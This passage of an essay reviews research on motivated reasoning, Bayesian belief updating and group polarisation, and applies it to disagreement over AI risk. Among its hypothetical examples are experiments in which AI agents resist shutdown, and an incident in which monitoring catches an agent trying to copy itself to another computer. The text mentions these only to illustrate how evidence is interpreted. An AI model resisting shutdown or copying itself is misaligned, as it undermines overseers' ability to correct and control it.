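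The finding that people judge evidence by its conclusion is well supported. The claim that numeracy makes this bias worse is not well supported, and if the effect exists, it seems to be limited to some topics. This matters for AI because people on both sides of the debate like to say that their cleverest opponents are the best at fooling themselves. Kahan's experiment was the strongest evidence for that idea, but it has not held up well enough to justify the accusation.

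### The German experiment on AI

*Motivated reasoning about artificial intelligence in public policy* (Hemesath and Tepe, 2025) applied the same method to AI. Germans read tables comparing an AI system with a human, or with a conventional machine, on one of three tasks. One table showed that 348 applicants for parking permits were satisfied and 98 dissatisfied when clerks handled their applications, compared with 202 and 41 when an AI did. The clerks had more satisfied applicants, but the AI satisfied a larger share of its applicants, 83% compared with 78%. The other tables covered the safety of self-driving cars and predictions of which prisoners would reoffend after early release. For each task, some people saw a table in which the AI did better and others one in which it did worse.

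Hemesath and Tepe also gave some people the same numbers with neutral labels, such as "Municipality A" and "Municipality B". Attitudes to AI made no difference to how well people read these tables, so fans of AI were not simply better at arithmetic.

Before showing participants a table, the researchers measured their general attitude to AI and whether they wanted the government to regulate it more strictly. General attitude included whether people found AI impressive or sinister and whether they expected it to be useful or to make mistakes. The results table compares participants who saw the real labels with those who saw the neutral ones.

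| Task | Participants | Average share correct | Influence of general attitude to AI | Influence of opinion on regulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parking permits | 1,692 | 52% | About 20 points better when the answer strongly suited them, over 20 points worse when it strongly did not | No reliable influence |
| Self-driving cars | 2,464 | 66% | Similar to parking permits | Slight and uncertain |
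| Reoffending | The same 2,464 | 61% | Much worse when the answer was unwelcome, no better when it was welcome | Up to 15 points worse when the answer was unwelcome |

The 20-point figures apply to people whose attitudes very strongly matched or contradicted the correct answer. People with mild opinions of AI would have shown much less bias. The researchers also combined people who liked AI with people who disliked it in these calculations, so the figures do not show which group was more biased.

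People's general attitudes to AI biased them on all three tasks, while their opinions on regulation clearly did so only on the one about prisoners. Hemesath and Tepe suggest that attitudes to AI have deeper emotional roots than opinions about what the government should do. Measurement problems may also partly explain the weak result for regulation. Answers to the four statements about regulation were only weakly correlated, so the main analysis used just one statement. When Hemesath and Tepe tried another of the four, opinions on regulation had a considerably stronger influence.

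The bias was about the same across ages, education levels and political views, although the samples were too small to rule out modest differences. The experiment is therefore good evidence that people's feelings about AI can distort how they read facts about it, but weak evidence that group loyalty plays a part, since a person can find AI sinister without belonging to a group that holds that view.

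The parking permit study also involved much lower stakes than the dispute over AI, which concerns people's survival, and participants could find the correct answer by dividing numbers in the table. Evidence about future AI systems is much less clear. On Kunda's theory, this should leave more room for bias, but Hemesath and Tepe did not test that.

### How these tests go wrong

The simplest mistake is to leave out a version of the evidence with the result reversed. Strömbäck and colleagues showed every participant a table in which crime fell after refugees arrived, and nobody saw one in which it rose. The people who misread it might have been worse at reading such tables in general. They partly addressed this by including a table about skin lotion and controlling for numeracy, but a reversed version would have been a better check.

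Researchers who reverse the evidence also need to compare people on different sides. In *COVID-19 and Politically Motivated Reasoning*, 1,114 Democrats and Republicans read tables about masks, lockdowns, vaccines and other pandemic topics. On some topics, people read one version of the table far more accurately than the other. Democrats and Republicans both showed this pattern, and the two parties did not differ reliably on any topic. Researchers who had tested only Democrats might have mistaken the pattern for a strong political bias. Most likely, both groups had similar expectations about how the disease behaved, and these influenced how they interpreted the numbers.

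Differences in expectation are harder to account for when they follow party lines. Stagnaro and colleagues asked people in advance what they believed about each policy. People were 6 points more likely to be right when the answer matched what they already believed. Even after adjusting for those beliefs, they were 8 points more likely to be right when the answer suited their politics, which suggests that expectations do not explain the whole effect. The German attitude scale cannot separate the two in this way, because it combines disliking AI with expecting it to make mistakes.

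Participants may also answer a different question from the one they were asked. In the gun task, researchers ask what the table shows, but someone in a hurry may say what she thinks gun bans do. If her answer contradicts the table, researchers would mark it wrong, although she might be right about gun bans. Cities that ban handguns may differ from other cities in many ways, so the table would not prove that the ban had caused anything. Paying people for correct answers makes this confusion less likely because it gives them a reason to read the question carefully.

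The difficulty of the task also affects how much bias a study finds. *Motivated Numeracy* (Lindholm, Isohanni and Svenson, 2023) found that people's first readings of a political table leaned towards their own ideology, and that this bias dropped significantly when the researchers simplified the problem. An experimenter who uses a table that most people misread will therefore find more bias than one who prints the percentages.

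A failure to find bias can also mislead. *Motivated reasoning about climate change* describes an experiment in which numeracy did not reliably change how far people favored their own side, but the data were too weak to show that it had no influence. Hemesath and Tepe lost part of their study to a simple mistake. They had to discard a fourth task, about an AI that finds tumours in medical images, because they had accidentally reversed the values and labels in two of the tables.

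Even a sound experiment reveals little about any one person. A bias of 9.3 points could arise if the politics of the answer changed the responses of only about one person in eleven. A sceptic who misreads a study of AI risk may well do so because the arithmetic is easy to get wrong, which is also why most people misread the skin cream table.

A critic can test an opponent by comparing his responses to existing studies with similar methods but opposite results. Suppose a sceptic dismisses as artificial an experiment in which AI agents resisted shutdown. The critic can check how the sceptic responded to equally artificial experiments in which the agents behaved well. If he accepted those, he has applied his standard to one side only. The same is true of a worried researcher who accepts the first kind of experiment but calls the second kind unrealistic.

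## Telling biased reasoning from reasonable updating

A sceptic of AI risk who would praise a study if its AI agents obeyed a shutdown order, but criticise it if the agents refused, is not necessarily biased. If the sceptic has good reasons to expect obedience, a refusal is surprising, and it makes sense to check surprising results more carefully, just as a cook would suspect a thermometer that showed water boiling at 60°C.

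When Lord, Ross and Lepper published the death penalty experiment in 1979, they did not blame the students for putting more trust in the study that supported their views. They objected that the students then used this lopsided reading to become even surer of those views. Several researchers have since argued that becoming surer in this way can also be reasonable.

### Two people and one report

Suppose Maya and Tom each think there is a 50% chance that a new technology is dangerous. A research institute then reports that it is. Maya thinks the institute would publish such a report 80% of the time if the technology were dangerous and 20% of the time if it were safe. The likelihood ratio is 4, so by Bayes' rule her even odds become 4 to 1, or an 80% chance that the technology is dangerous.

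Tom believes that a rival industry funds the institute, paying for attacks on technologies that work well and ignoring dangerous ones because they will fail anyway. He therefore expects an alarming report 40% of the time if the technology is dangerous and 60% if it is safe. His ratio is 0.67, so his odds become 2 to 3 and his estimate falls to 40%. Maya and Tom agreed before reading the report and are now 40 points apart, though neither wanted a particular answer.

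Tom needs a rather specific belief to end up there. If he thought the institute would raise the alarm whatever the truth, his ratio would be 1 and he would stay at 50%. Similarly, someone who distrusts AI companies has a reason to ignore their warnings, but not to feel safer each time they issue one.

### How mixed evidence can make both sides surer

In *Belief polarization is not always irrational*, Jern, Chang and Kemp (2014) give an example of how background beliefs can lead people to draw opposite conclusions from the same evidence. Two people glance at an unfinished chess game between Smith and Jones and agree that white is winning. One thinks Smith is playing white and concludes that Smith is the better player, while the other thinks Smith is playing black and concludes that Jones is better.

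They use the same idea to reinterpret the death penalty experiment. Suppose Alice is 80% sure that the death penalty deters murder, and also 80% sure that most experts think it does not. Bob is 80% sure that it does not deter murder, and also 80% sure that most experts think it does. Both assume that when the experts are right, nine in ten studies reach the correct conclusion. When the experts are wrong, their prejudices counteract the evidence, so each study is equally likely to reach the right or wrong conclusion.

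Alice and Bob now read one study on each side. Such a split would happen 50% of the time if the experts were wrong but only 18% of the time if they were right, so both become more confident that the experts are wrong. Alice thinks the experts reject deterrence and Bob thinks they accept it, so her belief in it rises from 80% to about 88% and his falls from 20% to about 12%. In the AI dispute, mixed results could likewise make someone who thinks most experts are complacent more worried, and someone who thinks most of them are alarmist less worried.

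Jern and colleagues claim only that the published results cannot rule out that the students in 1979 thought this way. They ran their own experiment on a subject nobody had strong feelings about. They asked 417 people to diagnose a patient who had one of four invented diseases, two in each of two classes. A chart of how common each disease was showed that one class was more likely. Participants said which class they thought it was and how sure they were, then saw two test results that contradicted each other.

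In one version, one test indicated the most common disease in the more likely class, and the other indicated a very rare disease in the less likely class. The second result was probably a mistake, so participants had reason to become more confident in their diagnosis. When the researchers also asked which test was more likely to be accurate, 43% of participants became more confident, compared with 22% of a control group whose tests indicated only the class. In another version with the same chart, one test indicated the rarer disease in the more likely class, and the other indicated the more common disease in the less likely class. Participants had reason to become less confident, and 63% did, compared with 39% of the control group.

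People's prior beliefs therefore influenced them in the direction that Bayes' rule requires, without any loyalty or fear. But many participants did not follow the rule. When the researchers left out the question about accuracy, the most common response among people who should have become more confident was to become less confident.

### Why whole groups can move apart

These examples explain how two people can diverge, but experimenters usually find that most believers become surer and most doubters become more doubtful. *Apparent Bias* (Benoît and Dubra, 2019) points out that this pattern needs its own explanation. If people's background beliefs were unrelated to their opinions, some pairs would move apart, others would move together, and the overall gap would stay the same.

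Their main example is an experiment by the psychologist Scott Plous. He asked supporters and opponents of nuclear deterrence to read about a real false alarm that had put American nuclear forces on heightened readiness for three minutes. Officials quickly recognised the mistake. Afterwards, supporters considered deterrence safer than they had before reading, and opponents considered it more dangerous.

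The article can support either more or less confidence in deterrence, depending on whether it matters more that the safeguards worked or that the warning system failed. Most participants already knew about the incident. Benoît and Dubra suggest that such incidents had partly led people who put more weight on safeguards to become supporters, and people who put more weight on breakdowns to become opponents. Each group then read more evidence of the same kind and interpreted it the same way as before. Consistent with this, Plous found that people who thought the safeguards mattered more became more confident in deterrence, while those who thought the breakdown mattered more became less confident.

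An AI company's monitoring software might similarly catch an agent trying to copy itself to another computer. The news will reassure a reader who thinks good monitoring is enough and alarm one who thinks a safe agent would never have tried. If both formed their opinions from similar incidents in the past, each new incident will make them disagree more.

The theory and a theory of bias make different predictions about unfamiliar evidence. Suppose participants in the nuclear experiment had instead read that psychologists find people good at weighing risks, but neuroscientists find them unpredictable under extreme threat. If the theory is right, participants' reactions would depend on which science they trusted more, which has little to do with whether they trust safeguards. Some people would become surer and others less sure, but supporters and opponents would not move apart as groups. If people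 were simply defending their side, unfamiliar evidence should divide the two groups too.

A little evidence supports this prediction. Arthur Miller and colleagues found that people reported their views moving further apart after reading about the death penalty, but not after reading about affirmative action, and suggested that the arguments about affirmative action may have been less familiar. Benoît and Dubra caution against relying heavily on this evidence, because the experiments were not designed to test their theory.

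Their theory also implies that experts who know the same evidence and still disagree are especially likely to move further apart, which observers often take as a sign of stubbornness. If the theory is right, two AI researchers who become more entrenched after every new incident may make more progress by arguing about how reliable safeguards are than by citing more incidents.

The philosopher Kevin Dorst thinks that such models leave out the most puzzling feature of polarisation, which is that people can predict it. Under standard Bayesian theory, a person's current belief must equal her best estimate of what she will reasonably believe later. Before the institute publishes anything, Maya thinks there is a 50% chance that it will report danger, which would raise her belief to 80%, and a 50% chance that it will not, which would lower it to 20%. The average is 50%, her current belief.

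Dorst observes in *Polarization is Not (Standard) Bayesian* that we can often predict how our opinions will develop, because we know who we will be spending time with. Suppose a graduate is about to join an AI safety group and is fairly sure that she will be more worried in a year. If she thinks her future worry will be a reasonable response to evidence, she should be more worried now. Otherwise, she should distrust the change when it comes. The same applies to a graduate who is about to join a company and expects to become less worried. Dorst does not think this makes such people irrational, and argues in *Rational Polarization* that predictable polarisation can be rational, but only if we give up some of the standard assumptions that the other models share.

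### Experiments that confuse party with prior belief

Critics have also raised the Bayesian objection to experiments in which researchers reverse a study's conclusion or change which party endorses a proposal. Such experiments show that politics caused the different responses only if the switch changes nothing else that affects how people reason. Tappin, Pennycook and Rand (2020) argue in *Thinking clearly about causal inferences of politically motivated reasoning* that the switch often does change something else.

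Prior belief is the clearest case. When researchers change a report from "AI agents resisted shutdown" to "AI agents complied", they make it both less welcome and more surprising to some readers. A small calculation shows how much the surprise could matter.

Suppose a sceptic gives a 10% chance that a technology is dangerous and a worried person gives a 90% chance. Both think an unknown institute is equally likely to be careful, in which case it always reports the truth, or careless, in which case it tosses a coin to decide what to report. Neither person wants to reach a particular answer.

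| Reader | The institute reports | Chance of danger, before and after | Chance that the institute is careful, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptic | Danger | 10% → 25% | 50% → 17% |
| Sceptic | No danger | 10% → 4% | 50% → 64% |
| Worried person | Danger | 90% → 96% | 50% → 64% |
| Worried person | No danger | 90% → 75% | 50% → 17% |

Each reader thinks much better of the institute when it agrees with them. An experimenter who asked only about the quality of the institute's work would think both readers were biased, although both followed Bayes' rule exactly. Both readers also move towards the report's conclusion each time, however little they think of the institute. If a reader moves away from it, surprise alone cannot explain the change, and something like Tom's theory about the rival industry must also be involved.

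One way around the difficulty is to measure people's prior beliefs and compare how they update with what Bayes' rule requires. *Bayesian or biased?*, by Tappin, Pennycook and Rand, reports such a comparison. People who did better on a test of analytic thinking ended up closer to the unbiased answer, and there was little sign that analytic thinking made political bias worse. This is further evidence against the idea that the most intelligent people on each side are the best at fooling themselves.

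### If the distrust is itself motivated

The formal models take people's existing beliefs and their trust in sources as given, and don't explain where those beliefs came from. Tom updates correctly given his opinion of the institute, but he may have formed that opinion because the institute once criticised a company he admires, or because his friends make fun of the institute. If so, his conclusion would still partly reflect what he wants to believe, even though his latest update was correct.

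Little and Nunnari (2025), in *Does Partisanship or Arguing Activate Political Motivated Reasoning?*, note that people respond to new information in similar ways whether their confidence comes from real evidence or from a motive. Experimenters who adjust for prior beliefs can therefore underestimate motivated reasoning, because the adjustment removes any bias that shaped those beliefs before the experiment. Without the adjustment, they can overestimate it.

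One sign of reasonable updating is that people revise their trust in a source when it turns out to be right or wrong. *Facts Over Partisanship* describes three experiments in which participants repeatedly saw messages from sources on their own side or the other side and learned from feedback which sources were reliable. Their trust responded to the evidence. Distrust like Tom's may therefore be correctable when the facts soon become known. People seldom get such feedback on warnings about AI systems that do not yet exist, so they can keep a mistaken opinion of a source for years, whether or not motivated reasoning produced it.

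### A message that should change nothing

In *The Fake News Effect*, the economist Michael Thaler (2020) gives people a message from which an unbiased person could learn nothing about its source. Prior beliefs therefore can't explain any pattern in whom people trust.

One question concerned crime under President Obama. Participants read that there were 54 murders and manslaughters per million Americans in 2008, and estimated the rate in 2016. They had to choose a number they thought was equally likely to be too high or too low. Suppose a participant chose 50. She then saw a message saying that the true answer was greater than 50, or that it was less. The message came either from "True News", which is always right, or from "Fake News", which is always wrong, and she had to say how likely it was to have come from True News.

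Suppose the message is "greater". True News would send it if the answer were above 50, and Fake News would send it if the answer were below 50. She has just put the chance of each at one half, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the message gives her no evidence about which source sent it.

Thaler's model adds a motive to Bayes' rule. He writes it in logarithms, but in terms of odds it is:

odds of True News after the message = odds before × likelihood ratio × e^(φ × (m<sub>true</sub> − m<sub>fake</sub>))

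Here m<sub>true</sub> is how attractive it would be, given the message, to believe that the source is truthful, m<sub>fake</sub> is how attractive it would be to believe that it is lying, and φ is how susceptible the person is to such attractions. If φ is 0, the last term is 1 and the equation is ordinary Bayes' rule. In the experiment the likelihood ratio is 1, so only the motive can make people trust one message more than the other. The design also rules out some biases unrelated to politics, such as changing one's mind too little, because they would affect both messages equally.

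Thaler ran the experiment online in June 2018, and 987 Americans passed his checks on attention and understanding. He excluded 90 who liked both parties equally. Accurate answers improved participants' chances of a $10 bonus. On nine political topics, participants thought messages that suited their party were 9.1 percentage points more likely to be true than messages that did not. The difference was clear on eight of the nine topics individually, and larger among stronger partisans. On neutral topics, such as the latitude of the centre of the United States, participants trusted messages less than those that suited their party but more than those that did not. Thaler found the same bias in a new sample a year later.

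The average rating was about 57%, so the gap of 9.1 points is roughly what would result if a welcome message had a likelihood ratio 1.45 times that of an unwelcome one. This distortion is real but modest. By comparison, Maya's honest opinion of the institute gave its report a likelihood ratio of 4.

Participants also trusted false messages about 6 points more than true ones on political topics, but not on neutral ones. A false message pointed in the direction of the person's existing error, so someone whose guess was too high was told that the true answer was even higher. Thaler infers that the same motives had partly caused the original errors. If so, some of the prior beliefs that other researchers adjust for are themselves the result of motivated reasoning.

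Half of the participants guessed again after seeing the message. They more readily followed messages that suited their party, and they were more likely to follow messages that moved them away from the average guess than messages that moved them towards it. People's guesses can therefore move further apart in response to messages that contain no information. The second guesses also suggest that participants were not only expressing support for their party, because they could have done that with their first guess.

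It is hard to rule out that people trust agreeable messages more for a reason other than bias. They might guess hastily at first, then reflect and move closer to their party's opinion, and so trust messages that fit their new view. Thaler found that people spent almost the same time, about 15 seconds, on agreeable and disagreeable messages. This gives no sign that they thought harder about one kind, but it is not conclusive.

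### Motives assigned by chance

Democrats and Republicans know different things, so another solution is to give people a new loyalty to a group they have no special knowledge about. Hubeny, Nahon and Gawronski (2026) did this in *Understanding Partisan Bias in Judgments of Misinformation*, in two experiments with 1,411 American adults. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Is Information or Motivation to Blame for Partisan Beliefs?*, participants took a sham personality test that supposedly showed they belonged to Team Spain or Team Greece, while others got no team. They then judged whether statements such as "Spain has produced more Nobel Prize winners than Greece" were true.

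The researchers measured how well people could tell true statements from false ones separately from how readily they accepted statements in general. People accepted statements that flattered their own team more readily than statements that flattered the other team. The researchers had assigned people to teams at random, so the members of Team Spain knew no more about Spain than anyone else did.

The experiment shows that a group identity can bias judgement even when people have the same knowledge. It does not show how much of the disagreement between real parties comes from identity, because real partisans also differ in what they have read and whom they trust. The effect of such a weak loyalty is striking, but participants may have cared so little about the true answer that a slight preference was enough to decide their judgement.

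Little and Nunnari used more realistic information and looked at the order in which people received it. The order should not change the conclusion of someone who reasons by Bayes' rule, but it may change the conclusion of someone with a motive, because once she knows which answer she wants, she will interpret later information to favor it.

In their first study, participants read about real American ballot proposals that had supporters and opponents in both parties. Before reading the reasons for or against a proposal, some participants learned which party's politicians supported it. Others learned this afterwards. An endorsement from a person's own party had more than twice as much influence as a reason in favor. But the endorsement had no more influence when it came first, so there was no sign that it changed how people read the reasons. Participants may have taken it as information about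 whether the proposal was good.

The second study left out the parties and randomly assigned people to argue for or against a proposal. Among people who learned their side only after reading the information, those assigned to argue in favor were about 7% more likely to say they would vote for the proposal than those assigned to argue against it. Among people who knew their side before reading, the difference was nearly 12%. Everyone read the same kind of material, so knowing their side beforehand must have affected how people took it in.

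Thaler found political bias and Little and Nunnari's first study did not, but Thaler asked about guns, crime and climate change, which the parties had fought over for years, while Little and Nunnari used ballot proposals that had support from both sides. For many voters, AI may still be more like the ballot proposals. The study of arguing is more relevant to people who argue about AI in public every week, whichever side they are on.

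### What happens when people meet contrary facts

If people mainly defend their group's beliefs, facts that contradict those beliefs should barely weaken them, or even strengthen them. Brendan Nyhan and Jason Reifler reported such a "backfire" effect in 2010. Participants read an article in which President Bush implied that Iraq had had weapons of mass destruction. Conservatives who also read a correction were more likely than other conservatives to believe that Iraq had had them.

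Benoît and Dubra think the correction partly caused the backfire. It included the facts that Iraq had once had chemical weapons and that Saddam Hussein had decided to destroy them, but did not make clear that he had done so. Participants then had to say whether Iraq had had an active programme, the ability to produce weapons and large stockpiles that it hid or destroyed just before the invasion. A careful reader might have found some support for that in the correction. A year later, Nyhan and Reifler used a plainer correction and a simpler question, and found no backfire. They offered other explanations for the difference too, including that Republicans in general had become less likely to believe Iraq had had the weapons. Many people who cite the backfire result don't mention the later one.

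Wood and Porter (2019), in *The Elusive Backfire Effect*, tested for the backfire effect on dozens of divisive issues and could not produce it. Coppock (2022), in *Persuasion in Parallel*, argues that people on opposite sides generally move in the same direction and by similar amounts when they receive the same information. *The Fairest Test*, an essay by a researcher who worked with Porter and Wood on misinformation about Covid-19, describes the same pattern in several countries. The researcher had expected the opposite, and could still imagine defenders of the older theory replying that the beliefs were not worth defending, the information was not emotional enough and the issues were too remote.

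In *Evidence Can Change Partisan Minds but Less So in Hostile Contexts*, Kim reports two experiments in which partisans accepted both welcome and unwelcome information as long as nothing provoked their feelings about the other side. They were harder to persuade in hostile conditions. A sceptic who ignores evidence of AI risk during an insulting online argument might accept it from a calm report, and a worried person might likewise accept evidence that a feared danger has not appeared.

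A person who moves towards the evidence may still be biased, since a motive could make the movement smaller than the evidence warrants. Researchers who compare movements only in percentage points could also mistake a difference in starting estimates for a difference in open-mindedness. In the table above, a report of danger raises the sceptic's estimate by 15 points and the worried person's by only 6, although both multiply their odds by 3.

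Climate change shows how hard it is to infer people's motives from their failure to change their minds. Suppose a man doubts that humans are warming the planet and reads a study that finds they are. If he is confident in his opinion and doesn't find the study credible, he should hardly change his mind, even if he only wants the truth. He would respond in much the same way if he wanted to protect his standing among friends who share his doubts. In *Rational Irrationality*, Cook and Lewandowsky (2016) show that models like those of Jern and colleagues can also reproduce cases where people change their beliefs in opposite directions in response to climate evidence, without breaking Bayes' rule.

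Political ideology also doesn't reliably predict who will resist evidence. In 2025 Shauna Bowes, Cory Clark and colleagues published an adversarial collaboration, a study that researchers with rival theories design together. Some of them expected conservatives to be more rigid, others expected people at both extremes to be, and others expected no difference. They measured how far Americans changed their beliefs in response to evidence. Conservatives and people with extreme views were more rigid on some measures, but the differences were very small and inconsistent. Someone's politics is therefore a poor reason to assume that they have ignored the evidence about AI.

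### What would count as evidence of motive

Becoming surer after mixed evidence, or calling an unwelcome study weak, does not by itself show that a person's reasoning is motivated. The following would be better evidence, whichever side the person is on.

- **Every possible result strengthens the belief.** Jern and colleagues give the example of a gambler who becomes surer that a roulette wheel favors red whether the ball lands on red, black or green. No set of prior beliefs can justify this. A worried researcher would be making the same mistake if he took an AI agent's resistance to shutdown as a sign of danger and its compliance as an equally good sign that it was hiding something. So would a sceptic who thought that resistance proved the agent was clumsy and compliance proved it was harmless, and felt reassured by both.
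- **The person responds to something that contains no information.** If people trust an anonymous message more because it suits them, when they have no grounds for thinking it more likely to be true, their prior beliefs cannot be the reason.
- **The order of the facts changes the conclusion.** Two groups read the same papers on AI risk, and those who knew beforehand which side they would have to defend end up further towards that side.
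- **An interest acquired by chance changes the belief.** This is most convincing when the people who acquired it learned nothing that the others did not.
- **The standard changes after the result is known.** A critic who approved an experiment's design in advance can reasonably suspect an error if the outcome astonishes him. He has less excuse for rejecting it because of a feature that he had already seen and accepted.

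## What discussion among like-minded people does to their views

People can weigh every argument fairly and still go wrong if most of the arguments they hear come from people who agree with them. Psychologists have studied this effect, which they call group polarisation, since the 1960s. After discussion, members of a like-minded group become more extreme in the direction they already leaned. In the death penalty experiment, people on opposite sides reported moving further apart after reading the same evidence. Group polarisation can drive two camps apart even if they never meet.

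### From the "risky shift" to group polarisation

The research began with James Stoner's 1961 master's thesis, *A comparison of individual and group decisions involving risk*, which tested the common belief that groups are more cautious than individuals. Stoner asked people to advise an imaginary person who had to choose between a safe option and a risky one with a bigger reward. In a later dilemma of the same kind, Helen makes a comfortable living writing cheap westerns and is considering a serious novel, which might make her name or earn nothing. Participants state the lowest chance of success at which she should try. Stoner's participants accepted lower chances after discussing the problems in a group, and other researchers found the same result in a dozen countries and called it the risky shift.

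The name turned out to be wrong, because groups became more cautious on some dilemmas, such as whether a father of two with no savings should sell his life insurance to buy shares. People had leaned towards caution on that dilemma before they talked, just as they had leaned towards boldness on Helen's. Discussion strengthened whichever tendency the group started with.

In 1969 Serge Moscovici and Marisa Zavalloni found the same thing in the political attitudes of French students. They studied 140 male secondary school students, according to Simply Psychology's *Group Polarization in Psychology*. The students liked President de Gaulle and disliked Americans, and discussion strengthened both attitudes. A year later David Myers and George Bishop grouped high school students by their racial attitudes, and discussion widened the gap between the more and the less prejudiced groups. Brauer, Judd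 and Gliner (1995), in *The Effects of Repeated Expressions on Attitude Polarization During Group Discussions*, count more than 200 studies in which discussion made opinions more extreme when everyone in the group already leaned the same way.

### Hearing new arguments for one's own side

The simplest explanation is that people in the group hear new arguments for the side they already favor, which requires no loyalty or vanity. Suppose five friends discuss the claim that an AI company will lose control of one of its systems within ten years. All five know the same argument against the claim, and each knows two arguments for it that the others have never heard. Everyone starts with two arguments for and one against. After they have all shared their arguments, everyone has ten for and still only one against.

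We can use Bayes' rule to calculate how far this could move them. If each friend would start at even odds without any arguments, and each argument doubles or halves the odds, then the odds before the discussion are 2 × 2 × ½ = 2 to 1, or a probability of 67%. Afterwards they are 2<sup>10</sup> × ½ = 512 to 1, or 99.8%, even though nobody has lied, ignored anything or wished for a particular answer.

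The multiplication is correct only if the ten arguments are independent and the friends have no reason to think they are hearing a slanted selection. The table shows what the odds should be if either assumption is false.

| What the arguments really amount to | Odds | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Ten separate arguments for and one against, and there are no others | 512 to 1 | 99.8% |
| The ten arguments for are versions of only three, and there is one against | 4 to 1 | 80% |
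| Ten separate arguments for, but people outside the group know nine more against | 1 to 1 | 50% |

The second row describes friends who have all read the same few essays and retell them in different words. The third describes friends who met because they already found the claim persuasive. These friends can't know what the nine missing arguments are, but they know how they met, so they should expect that some arguments are missing.

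Brauer and colleagues found that repetition itself can make opinions more extreme. They put 140 students into groups of four whose members were on the same side of five political issues. The students talked in pairs for a minute at a time, on a schedule that varied how often they stated their own opinion on an issue separately from how often they heard someone else's. The more often students had stated an opinion, the more extreme it became, especially in groups whose members repeated one another's arguments. In a second experiment, the effect was stronger when the researchers told students to reuse each other's arguments than when they told them not to. A repeated argument is not new evidence, so this part of the shift is hard to defend as reasonable, although some students may have thought of new reasons while they talked.

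### Comparing oneself with the others

People also like to be slightly ahead of their group in whatever direction the group admires. A typical participant advises Helen to write her novel if it has a 4 in 10 chance of success, and guesses that most others would want 5 or 6 in 10. During the discussion, participants learn that the others are just as bold, and some are bolder, so anyone who wants to stay ahead has to accept a lower chance of success. Researchers have produced a shift by showing people one another's positions without any arguments, though it is usually smaller than the shift after a real discussion. A safety researcher who thinks of herself as unusually alert to danger might similarly become more worried on finding that her new colleagues are all as worried as she is.

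Psychologists argued for years about whether this second mechanism was needed. In *Persuasive argumentation and social comparison as determinants of attitude polarization*, Eugene Burnstein and Amiram Vinokur maintained that new arguments were enough to explain the results. Their critics Glenn Sanders and Robert Baron thought people changed their views mainly because they compared them with other people's, and that arguments made the change easier.

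One way to decide between them is to bring together people from both sides of an issue to discuss it. The two halves of the group should move further apart if people mainly compare themselves with those who share their opinion, but closer together if they mainly respond to arguments, because each half would hear arguments it had been missing. *Depolarization of attitudes in groups* reports two such experiments with 455 undergraduates. The halves moved strongly towards each other. The groups also became somewhat more extreme overall, but this effect was small by comparison. The halves converged less on popular topics, presumably because people had already heard most of the arguments.

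Daniel Isenberg reviewed the experiments in 1986 and concluded that both mechanisms contributed and that arguments tended to have the larger effect. The balance probably depends on the question, since arguments matter more on questions of fact and comparison on questions of value. People in the AI dispute argue about both kinds of question, often in the same conversation.

### Standing apart from outsiders

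A theory from the 1980s, associated with the psychologist John Turner, holds that members conform to whoever best represents the group, meaning someone who differs a lot from outsiders and little from fellow members. Suppose three members put the chance of an AI disaster at 10%, 20% and 30%, and argue mostly with outsiders who put it at 5%. Each member's score is their distance from the outsiders divided by their average distance from the other two members. The scores are 0.33, 1.5 and 1.67, so the member at 30% represents the group best and the others will drift towards that figure.

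If the same three people argued mostly with outsiders who put the chance at 35%, the scores would be reversed and the group would drift towards 10%. The other two mechanisms do not imply this, so researchers could test the theory by changing only who a group thinks its opponents are. Of the three mechanisms, this one comes closest to identity-protective cognition, because members change their views to remain good members of the group. Someone who changes her view only because she has heard ten good arguments has no such motive.

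### Boulder and Colorado Springs

Political discussions outside the psychology laboratory can have the same result. Schkade, Sunstein and Hastie (2007), in *What Happened on Deliberation Day?*, studied 63 people from two Colorado cities, mostly liberal Boulder and mostly conservative Colorado Springs. Participants discussed global warming, affirmative action and civil unions for same-sex couples in groups with others from their own city. The liberals became more liberal on all three issues and the conservatives more conservative. Members of each group disagreed less with one another after the discussions, and the gap between the cities grew.

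The shift also appeared in what participants wrote anonymously, so they were not just saying what their neighbours wanted to hear. However, the experiment had only 63 participants, and because people in the same group influence one another, it provides far fewer than 63 independent results. It also cannot separate the effect of hearing new arguments from the effect of learning neighbours' opinions, since participants did both at the same time.

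Real groups last longer than an experiment, and people can leave them. Sunstein (2019), in *Conformity and the Dangers of Group Polarization*, points out that members who dislike the direction a group is taking tend to leave, which strengthens the polarisation. If six colleagues put a risk at 5%, 10%, 20%, 20%, 30% and 35%, their average is 20%. If the two least worried leave, the average rises to about 26%, although nobody has changed their mind. The four who remain will then hear fewer doubts in later discussions. In a company, the most worried people may leave instead, which lowers the average.

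### When like-minded groups become more accurate

Like-mindedness alone does not seem to be enough to mislead people about facts. Becker, Porter and Centola (2019) tested this in two online experiments, reported in *The Wisdom of Partisan Crowds*. Democrats and Republicans estimated the answers to factual questions on which the parties tend to disagree. They then saw estimates from members of their own party and could revise their answers. Both parties became more accurate, and the gap between them narrowed.

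Discussion can bring a like-minded group's average estimate closer to the truth if people who are close to the truth revise their estimates less than people who are far from it. Suppose the right answer is 100 and four people guess 90, 120, 150 and 200, an average of 140. If the person who guessed 200 is unsure and drops to 150 while the others stay where they are, the average falls to 127.5. Similarly, someone who exaggerates in the direction their party favors influences the other members less than those members influence them.

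Becker cautions in George Washington University's *Echo Chambers May Not Be as Dangerous as You Think* that the participants had a motive to be accurate, and that a group that wants to stir up controversy might behave differently. The participants also exchanged numbers, whereas the people in Colorado exchanged reasons on policy questions that have no answer to look up. Internal discussion might therefore make a safety organisation or an AI company better at predicting next year's test scores, while its members' views on what will happen in thirty years grow more alike without becoming more accurate.

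### Deliberative polls

A deliberative poll measures what a random sample of the public thinks after a few days of organised discussion. Fishkin, Siu and colleagues (2021), in *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?*, describe one called America in One Room, which gathered 526 registered voters in Dallas for a long weekend in September 2019. Another 844 voters answered almost the same questions but did not take part. The participants discussed 47 policy proposals in mixed groups of about 13, each with a moderator. They had briefing papers checked by experts from opposing sides, and they could question panels of experts. Nobody asked them to agree, and they gave their final answers confidentially.

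The parties started far apart on 26 of the proposals. Fishkin and colleagues defined this as at least 15% of each party taking the most extreme position, at opposite ends of the scale, with most of those in each party who had an opinion on the same side as its extremists. Stanford News (2021) reports that the parties moved closer together on 22 of these proposals, with statistically significant movement on 19.

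According to PolicyEd (2022), an educational website, participants eventually returned to their old views, though they remained more likely to take part in civic life. Perhaps they changed back because they had gone home to their usual friends and news sources. The poll also changed many things at once, so its results do not show whether the mixed company, the moderators or the balanced papers caused the initial change in views. In earlier polls that separated these elements, people who received only the information changed their minds little or not at all.

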